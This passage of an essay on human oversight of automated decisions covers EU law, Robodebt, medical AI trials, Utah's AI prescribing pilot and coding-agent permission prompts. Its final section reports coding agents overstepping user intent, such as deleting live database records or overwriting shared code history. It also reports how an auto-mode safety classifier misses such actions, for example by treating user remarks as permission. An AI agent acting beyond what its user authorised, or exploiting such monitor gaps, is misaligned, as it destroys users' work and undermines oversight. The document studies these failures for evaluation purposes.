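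In February 2025 the court went further on explanations, in a case about the Austrian arm of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data the agency had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

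### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

While the GDPR gives rights to the person affected, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk uses include judging creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding whether to grant, cut or reclaim public benefits.

The people who oversee such a system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

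- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article obliges the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. Neither article requires anyone to approve each decision. A benefits agency could comply by having a person on the loop if that suited the risks, much as the 2019 Ethics Guidelines would allow.

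Welfare advocates described an Australian case that shows why the power to override matters. Staff had noted on a disabled woman's record that debt recovery should pause while a tribunal reviewed her debt, but the automated process continued and they could not stop it. Article 14 would forbid a high-risk AI system whose design gave staff no way to override it.

The duty concerning automation bias is weaker. It requires the maker to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. An officer who has read a warning about over-reliance still has the same 300 files to review before lunch. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors she must catch.

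The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each stops 80 percent of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, 4 percent get past both (0.2 × 0.2). In practice, their mistakes will often coincide, because a false match is usually a face that resembles the wanted person, and a picture that misleads the first checker is likely to mislead the second. The second checker should catch more false matches by using different evidence, such as where the person was at the time.

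The two-person rule also has a wide exception. EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where someone who is misidentified can lose their freedom.

Robodebt might have fallen outside Article 14, because the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, and averaging was such a rule. A law aimed at capable AI can therefore miss simpler systems that do harm, as Robodebt did. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such systems, as it covers any automated processing of personal data.

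### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of Article 14's requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before that date. It cites late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up supervisory authorities.

| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
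|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit, hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

A private company's older system may never have to comply, because the rules apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the new regulation's preamble, selling a single unit by then exempts later units of the same type and model. A lender could therefore keep using a scoring system from 2027 for years with no duty under Article 14, as long as the design did not change significantly. Most AI developers update their products too often to benefit for long, but the exemption still favours old systems over better ones.

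The 47 recitals explaining the regulation's changes mention no change to the wording of Article 14. They describe a new power for the European Commission to limit several requirements, including Article 14, for AI in products where sector rules already give equal protection. The regulation also relaxes a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to support it, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The AI Act still separately requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

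A second proposal, which is not yet law, would change Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission's draft would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that automation could then become lawful simply because a business has designed its service around it. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group, but the objection seems right, because any lender can design a service that has no staff.

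The proposal may not survive in that form. A joint draft from two European Parliament committees in June largely preserved safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their own position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would begin once Parliament had settled its position. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

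### Whether people can do what the laws ask

All these rules assume that a competent person with enough authority will catch a useful share of a system's errors. The policy scholar Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. He then compared the policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice.

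Green concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. They are poor at telling algorithms' good advice from bad, so they accept wrong recommendations and overrule right ones. He found little reason to think that the usual remedies, such as explaining the algorithm's reasoning, would solve this. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he called the policies "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid responsibility for the harm.

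His second, more damaging point is that human oversight can do worse than waste money, because promising it can lead to more bad automation. An agency may get a flawed system approved by promising that an official will check the results, when it could never have defended the system without that promise.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before it could go ahead. This would shift the main human control from reviewing individual cases to choosing the system, or from human-in-the-loop to human-in-command. The process would be slow, and agencies would complain about the cost of testing. But Robodebt, which DHS launched nationwide without properly evaluating its own pilots,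 suggests that skipping the tests can cost more.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has run the kind of test that Green wanted. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), its researchers asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany to make a series of hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some got recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one the researchers had programmed to be fair.

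The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and lacked guidance on when to override a recommendation.

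The experiment covered only two professions in two countries. No real applicant gained or lost a job or loan, and people may be more careful when someone does. The experiment also tested for discrimination, which is hard to detect in a single file because a woman the AI refused unfairly may look much like one it refused for good reason. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. An officer checking a Robodebt letter had an easier task, since one set of payslips could prove the software wrong. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to stop discrimination, but weaker evidence about errors that a document can expose.

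In a second experiment from 2025, University of Washington researchers had 528 people choose job candidates with or without the help of a simulated AI. Participants picked white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its preferences about 90 percent of the time. The participants were online volunteers, not recruiters, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had not resisted biased advice either.

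Better AI may make the problem worse. Wilson and colleagues discuss a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI made decisions together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI improved performance where people were stronger, but adding people lowered it where the AI was stronger. This fits the argument's third premise, though the people may still have been useful, since an average can hide a few disasters that only they would have prevented.

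There is still little evidence from working agencies. In 2026, Wilson and colleagues were still proposing to survey how often overseers override an AI and to observe them on the job. There will have been more than a year to run such studies by the time Article 14 applies to credit and benefits. An agency could start by testing its overseers with errors planted in its own files.

### Someone to appeal to

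These laws can still be defended against most of this evidence on the grounds that a human decision-maker is valuable even if she catches few errors, because the citizen then has someone who must listen, give reasons and answer for the result. Article 22 addresses these needs directly by giving people the right to put their side and contest a decision.

An appeal is also a better check than routine approval. The person appealing brings facts the system never had, such as a payslip or the date a job ended. Errors are far more common among disputed decisions than among all decisions, so the reviewer sees enough errors to stay practised at finding them. She also has more time for each case. An officer with 50 hours to review 1,000 decisions has three minutes for each, but if she reviews only the 50 that people appeal, she has an hour for each.

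Appeals can correct only the errors that people contest. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and 40 percent of those affected appeal, about the share who made contact in the Robodebt pilots. Even a perfect reviewer then corrects eight errors and leaves twelve. The people who don't appeal are often those with the least money, time or confidence. An agency can easily lower the share who appeal even further, as the failure to send a telephone number shows.

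People can also end up appealing to someone who has no power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system despite having little control over it. A named officer with two minutes per file would be in that position. For the defence to work, the officer needs the authority to change the decision and enough time to find out whether she should.

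Several members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside Robodebts because averaging income could not by itself prove what a person had earned. In those cases, human review worked as its defenders hope. The Department of Human Services followed the rulings for the people who had appealed, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal against the rulings, and other recipients could not easily learn of them because the tribunal did not publish such decisions.

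Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) address this. The commission wanted a clear path to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, rules and algorithms open to independent experts, and a body with the power to audit the systems. It also recommended publishing the tribunal's significant first-instance rulings on social security and alerting senior officials, who can change the rule for everybody, to those that raise important legal questions. None of these recommendations would bring back an official's check on every automated decision.

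## Medicine: fewer human checks and the loss of skill

In medicine, researchers can often count the errors that reviewers miss. A cancer that a radiologist missed usually causes symptoms later, whereas a borrower whom a bank wrongly refused may never find out. Trials can therefore test whether a human check helps patients. In breast screening, a large trial found that women did at least as well when software took over part of the checking.

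### Whether a doctor with AI beats either alone

A doctor who uses AI can do better than she did without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose she diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly on her own and the AI diagnoses 90. She overrules ten of the AI's answers. If she is right about four of those and the AI was right about the other six, together they get 88 right, two fewer than if she had accepted all its answers. She improves on the AI only if she corrects more errors than she introduces when she overrules it.

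Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this pattern when they pooled 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the review that Wilson and colleagues discuss. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination's score would fall at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores. Combinations outperformed both people alone and AI alone only where people were better than the AI to begin with, probably because someone who is good at a task can also tell good advice from bad.

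That review mostly covered older kinds of AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated it for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). AI agents found and read the studies, and the pooled results come from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People working with AI scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (interval 0.18 to 0.52 below). The second figure looks worse than in 2024, but the intervals overlap, so it doesn't show that people add less to newer AI.

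This is only indirect evidence about doctors. The experiments covered many kinds of task, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The researchers also checked just 30 papers at each step of the automated review. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is relevant to how hospitals might organise the work. But this is a correlation, so the division of work may not have caused the better results.

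### One reader instead of two

The MASAI trial tested such a division of labour in breast screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, software sent the scans it rated riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

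*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) then compared the number of interval cancers in each group. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. Some were already visible on the scan, while others grew afterwards.

The table combines interval-cancer rates from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), accuracy figures from Epocrates, and earlier results from the same trial in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The numbers of cancers and the catch rate with AI are calculated from those figures.

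| | Two readers, no AI | AI with one or two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 262 | about 338 |
| Interval cancers | about 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | about 82 (1.55 per 1,000) |
| Catch rate for cancers | 73.8% | about 80% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | – | 44% lower |

Radiologists did just over half as much reading, yet screening caught a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. If the whole reduction came from using one reader instead of two, about 88 percent of scans had a single reader.

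ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12 percent reduction in cancers diagnosed in the years after screening. The difference was only about 11 women, though, which could easily be chance. The firmer conclusion is that the AI group did not do appreciably worse, which was what the trial set out to test.

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. Without AI, the rest might have appeared at the next screening or much later. Some might never have caused harm, so some women may have been treated unnecessarily. Results from later screening rounds should help distinguish these cases.

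The gain may come partly from how the radiologists spent their time. Two people still examined the scans most likely to show cancer, much as the loan officer in the earlier illustration caught more errors by reading only the most doubtful files. This works only if the software is good at finding the doubtful cases. The interval cancers in MASAI are a check on this, because a cancer in a scan that the software wrongly rated as low-risk would often surface later.

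But the trial did not test the second reader separately, and two readers with AI might have found even more cancers than one reader with AI. It also did not include a group whose scans were read without any radiologist, so a hospital that wants to drop the remaining reader would need another trial. Still, the old arrangement had more human checks and found fewer cancers, which is evidence against assuming that every human check protects the patient.

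### Detection without the AI

A radiologist who reads 44 percent fewer scans also gets less practice, and MASAI doesn't show how well she would read if the software failed. The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Detection software marks possible growths on her screen as she works.

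The software helps doctors while they are using it. A pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, cited in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate (the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma) by 20 percent and reduced the share of adenomas that doctors missed by 55 percent. Most of the additional growths found were very small.

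Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how endoscopists perform without AI after they have started using it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres began using it for some examinations. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed the colonoscopies.

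Before the introduction, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent (145 of 648). HMP Global Learning Network gives the confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and The Hospitalist reports that it occurred at all four centres, though its size varied greatly.

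The study can't prove that AI caused the decline, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without it. Anything else that changed between the two periods could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose 74 percent after AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382. With more examinations to do, doctors may have been rushed or tired. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or the mix of patients could also have differed.

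Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over years. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and searched less carefully when it was off. That habit should fade after a few weeks without the software, while a lost skill would need retraining. Retesting the same doctors after such a break could distinguish the two.

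The decline may also have been less dangerous than it sounds. The Hospitalist reports that the number of advanced adenomas (the larger or more abnormal ones) per patient with at least one adenoma rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Multiplied by the share of patients with an adenoma, this gives about 6.3 advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods. The additional misses therefore seem to have been mostly smaller or less abnormal growths. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few to support any conclusion.

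Still, a loss of this size could cancel out the software's benefit. If AI raised the lower detection rate by the same 20 percent as in the trials, the rate with AI would be about 27 percent, slightly below the 28.4 percent the doctors had managed by themselves. The hospital would then be paying for software that left its detection rate roughly unchanged, and the rate would be lower whenever the software was unavailable.

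Nobody has yet clearly replicated the Polish result. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. Researchers at one Japanese hospital put detection software in half of their examination rooms from 2021 to 2023 and found no evidence of deskilling, though they too think larger and longer studies are needed to settle the question. The most convincing design would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more and then test them all without it.

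Hospitals could guard against loss of skill without waiting for that trial. They could switch off the software for some examinations each month and compare each doctor's detection rate with her earlier one. This would give her practice, which Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, and show whether she needed more. But some patients would have a less thorough examination, so the hospital would have to justify how often it switched the software off.

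### Utah loosens review in stages

Utah is deliberately reducing human review, whereas the change in the Polish doctors may have been unintended. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to patients in the state. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah waived its law requiring a licensed prescriber for this pilot, which will last a year and could run for two more.

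Patients photograph their face and fill in their medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight topical medicines. It may not prescribe pills, and it must block certain patients, including minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne, or refer them to a physician. Utah calls these preset limits "hard stops", and they apply at every stage.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of decreasing human review. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription before a pharmacy receives it (human-in-the-loop). Next, the software sends prescriptions itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards, once a week. Finally, physicians review a sample of at least 10 percent once a month. HealthDay reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second covers the next 400.

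Suppose that 1 percent of the software's prescriptions are wrong, each patient gets one prescription, and the physicians recognise every error they see. The stages would then reveal these numbers of errors on average:

| Stage | Prescriptions | Errors made | Errors revealed | When physicians find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval first | 100 | 1 | 1 | Before the patient gets the medicine |
| Weekly review of all | 400 | 4 | 4 | Up to about a week later |
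| Monthly 10 percent sample | each further 1,000 | 10 | 1 | Up to about a month later |

In the last stage, physicians review only monthly samples, so nine in ten errors go unseen unless a patient complains or the software refers the case. Physicians would also miss some of the errors in the samples. If a single reviewer recognised 80 percent of them, the samples would reveal eight of the 100 errors in every 10,000 prescriptions.

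For acne creams, that may be acceptable. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Review is also expensive compared with the service, which costs about $5 a month. If a physician earns $120 an hour and spends five minutes on a prescription, review by two physicians costs $20, or four months of subscription. A single reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors would pay for herself only if the average error cost more than $1,250.

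This justifies less review of these creams, but not of other drugs. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla wants to build AI for a much wider range of medical decisions, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes its chief medical adviser as saying that the company was exploring birth control. An error with birth control could cost far more than $1,250. A good record with creams would also be little evidence of how well the software judges a drug whose main danger is a blood clot.

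### How much evidence each step requires

To advance, Nolla must show that its software agrees with the reviewing physicians in at least 95 percent of cases and has missed no hard stops, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). It also needs the state's approval. This requirement is much better than relying on an organisation's vague sense that the system has been working well, but 100 patients provide little evidence.

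If physicians would disagree with the software in 8 percent of cases in the long run, it would still have an 18 percent chance of passing, which requires disagreement in no more than five of the first 100 cases. The test for hard stops is even weaker. If only five of the 100 patients had a condition that should trigger one, catching all five would be statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as 45 percent. Nolla also tested the software on more than 10,000 cases before the launch and found agreement above 96 percent, which helps, though these were the company's own tests.

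The agreement rate also doesn't measure accuracy. Two good dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient, so some disagreements are harmless. More worryingly, a physician who sees the software's choice first may accept it because of automation bias, which would raise the agreement rate without improving the prescriptions. The state could reduce this bias by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the software's choice.

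Even careful physicians would miss some errors if they worked from the same photographs and questionnaire as the software. A patient who doesn't know she is pregnant will answer the pregnancy question wrongly, and the physician will rely on the same wrong answer as the software. In an ordinary appointment, a dermatologist might also notice a suspicious mole on a patient's arm. The pilot would not record a missed mole at any stage, because it would not count as an error in the acne prescription.

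MASAI compared outcomes in more than 100,000 women before its researchers suggested that screening programmes consider using fewer readers. Utah's pilot, by contrast, has no comparison group of patients who see a dermatologist, so it can't show whether patients do better or worse with the software. A study of a cream can reasonably be smaller than one of cancer screening, but randomly assigning care to even a few hundred patients would provide more information about outcomes than counting how often physicians agree.

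### Planned loosening and drift

Utah's approach still differs from the erosion in the earlier cases. The state published the stages before the pilot began and specified the evidence required for each step, which someone outside the company must approve. When Citigroup raised the threshold for suspending trading in a stock, it had a reason at the time but did not review the decision for two years. I would call Utah's approach planned loosening and Citigroup's drift, because drift continues when nobody does anything.

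In Utah, by contrast, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot's exemption to 12 months. Unless the state extends it, the ordinary law then applies again and a licensed person must write every prescription.

The state can also tighten its conditions, as it did for an earlier pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew doctors' prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to that pilot in April, complaining that it had not been consulted. The state refused to suspend the pilot but removed two drugs. It also now requires 250 renewals within each group of medicines before review is reduced, rather than 250 in total. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

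Critics object to reducing human review, however carefully the state does it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that in such pilots human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. This is accurate, and the plan intends it. The objection is strongest if the remaining review is too limited to detect when the software gets worse.

### What would reverse a stage

The company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. Nolla then stops prescribing by itself, and physicians review every prescription again. The state can also end the pilot at any time for any reason.

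These triggers are all sudden events that somebody has to notice and report, so a gradual rise in minor errors might trigger none of them. Suppose an update raised the software's error rate from 1 to 5 percent. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10 percent sample would contain about five errors instead of one, which should make someone suspicious. At 100 a month, the sample would be only ten prescriptions, with a 60 percent chance of containing no errors.

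It would help if the state required a minimum number of reviewed prescriptions each month, whatever the volume, and set an agreement rate below which full review returns automatically, to match the 95 percent needed to advance. A new version of the software should probably also go back to an earlier stage, since the existing evidence is about the old one.

Full review requires enough physicians to do it. After a year of small monthly samples, a company with tens of thousands of patients may have few reviewers left, and those left will have had little practice. The company could then meet the requirement for full review only by pausing new prescriptions or rushing the reviews. A pause is tolerable for a service that treats acne, but would be much harder for one that renews heart medicines.

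### What the law counts as review

Utah is now considering permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law of 24 November that defines "meaningful review". A licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or approval by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information wouldn't count. The draft excludes nominal approval more explicitly than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does.

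By this definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot includes meaningful review. The draft would allow systems to act without such review, as in the later stages, but only under a temporary agreement with the state. Whoever controls such a system, including its developer, could be sued for malpractice, as a doctor can. This liability would give companies a reason to keep checks that are worth their cost to patients, even after the state stops requiring them.

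The draft may affect doctors differently. A clinician who follows a wrong AI output would be presumed to have acted properly, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Overruling the AI can be riskier than following it. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic cites, 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56 percent when no AI was involved and 73 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed.

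A doctor who expects such a jury has a reason to agree with the AI even when she doubts it, and her review then adds less. Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false alarms reduced the share siding with the patient to 49 percent. A second experiment suggests that doctors can also protect themselves in court by reading the scan before the AI flags it. About 75 percent of jurors sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, but 53 percent did so when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The extra reading takes longer, but it gives the doctor her own opinion to compare with the AI's.

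## Coding agents: permission prompts and their replacement

Utah is loosening human review of prescriptions in stages, each of which the state must approve. Software developers who work with AI agents have loosened their review further and faster. At the start of 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still asked its user to approve most actions by default. By December, a second AI model handled those approvals unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic counted approvals and refusals during this change, so there is better evidence on nominal approval for coding agents than for trading, weapons or welfare.

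### What a permission prompt asks

A coding agent is a language model with access to a developer's files and tools. Suppose a developer asks one to find out why a web shop charges some customers twice. The agent searches the code for the payment functions, reads them, edits a file and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers roughly 400,000 sessions, in which each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100.

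Some of these actions can do damage that never shows in the finished code. A command can delete a database, and reading the wrong file can expose a password. Claude Code's manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, therefore stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The developer sees the proposed command and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. This is the strictest form of human-in-the-loop oversight, with one approval for each action.

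The prompt gives her little information, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A prompt to run a setup script, for instance, shows the script's name but not what the script will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show only a one-line command, although a plan or a comparison of the old and new file would be more informative.

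### How often developers approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97 percent by August. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful developer would approve nearly all of them.

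The rise in the approval rate is more suspicious than its level. Over the same months, more users wrote standing rules that let familiar commands run without a prompt. The remaining prompts should therefore have been for riskier commands, which users would refuse more often. The refusal rate instead fell from 7 to 3 percent, so either the agent had improved or its users had stopped reading the prompts.

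By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing rule, and many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reported that 5 percent had rules allowing any command. Another 43 percent had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off entirely. In those sessions the developer had removed the check herself, without needing a manager or regulator to agree.

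By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans for whole tasks. They were evidently willing to disagree with the agent when it gave them something worth reading.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. These results suggest that a general lack of care doesn't explain why developers approve actions without looking closely.

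Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were less careful than the rest with six of the seven kinds of action. The sample wasn't representative and people were describing their own habits, so the comparisons are more reliable than the percentages. The comparisons still cast some doubt on laws that rely on making overseers aware of a risk, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does with automation bias.

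A high approval rate, even 97 percent, also doesn't necessarily mean that people trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver could also explain frequent approval.

### One dangerous command per session

To find out how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

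Anthropic then ran the same commands past its automated replacement for prompts, called auto mode. In auto mode a classifier, which is a second AI model, judges each proposed action and blocks it if it looks harmful. People caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier caught 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught the command, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

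| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The person would have stopped six commands that the classifier missed, an increase of about half a percentage point.

People caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, in line with their own catch rate of 13.6 percent. The commands it missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, much as a face that misleads one checker tends to mislead a second.

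The testers' attention also faded quickly. Early in a session, they refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5 percent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Bainbridge expected operators to lose their vigilance over a long run of trouble-free work, but these testers lost most of theirs within one session.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a developer spends five seconds on each prompt. At the testers' average catch rate, she stops one dangerous action for every ten hours she spends reviewing prompts. If the classifier also checks each action, she needs about 244 hours to stop one that the classifier would have missed. Few employers would pay for that much reviewing unless the action could be disastrous.

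### How far to trust the result

Anthropic gains from fewer prompts, because an agent that doesn't wait for its user can do more work. The company reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. It also designed the study and chose what to publish. The gap is probably too large for this conflict of interest to explain entirely, but an independent replication would be valuable.

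The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A developer who might lose a month of her own work has more reason to read a deletion command than a tester paid by a vendor to finish a session. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

The study's most serious limit is that it tested only one kind of error. A command can look ordinary and still be wrong for the project, such as one that changes the live shop when the developer meant the test copy. The developer may be able to tell the two apart when the classifier can't. The published results also omit how many harmless commands the reviewers refused, so they show only half of the reviewers' performance.

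Anthropic's own tests in March produced less favourable results. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It might, for example, treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

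The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. It first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then rechecks whatever it flagged. In March the second check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of harmless actions, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted that trade-off because frequent wrongful blocks would have brought back the interruptions that auto mode was supposed to end.

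Results from real work are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

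In tests by outside red teams, the classifier stopped most or all of the simulated attacks. Software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wanted more independent confirmation. He accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that a classifier with an 89 percent catch rate still lets through 11 percent of the commands it should stop.

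### The new default

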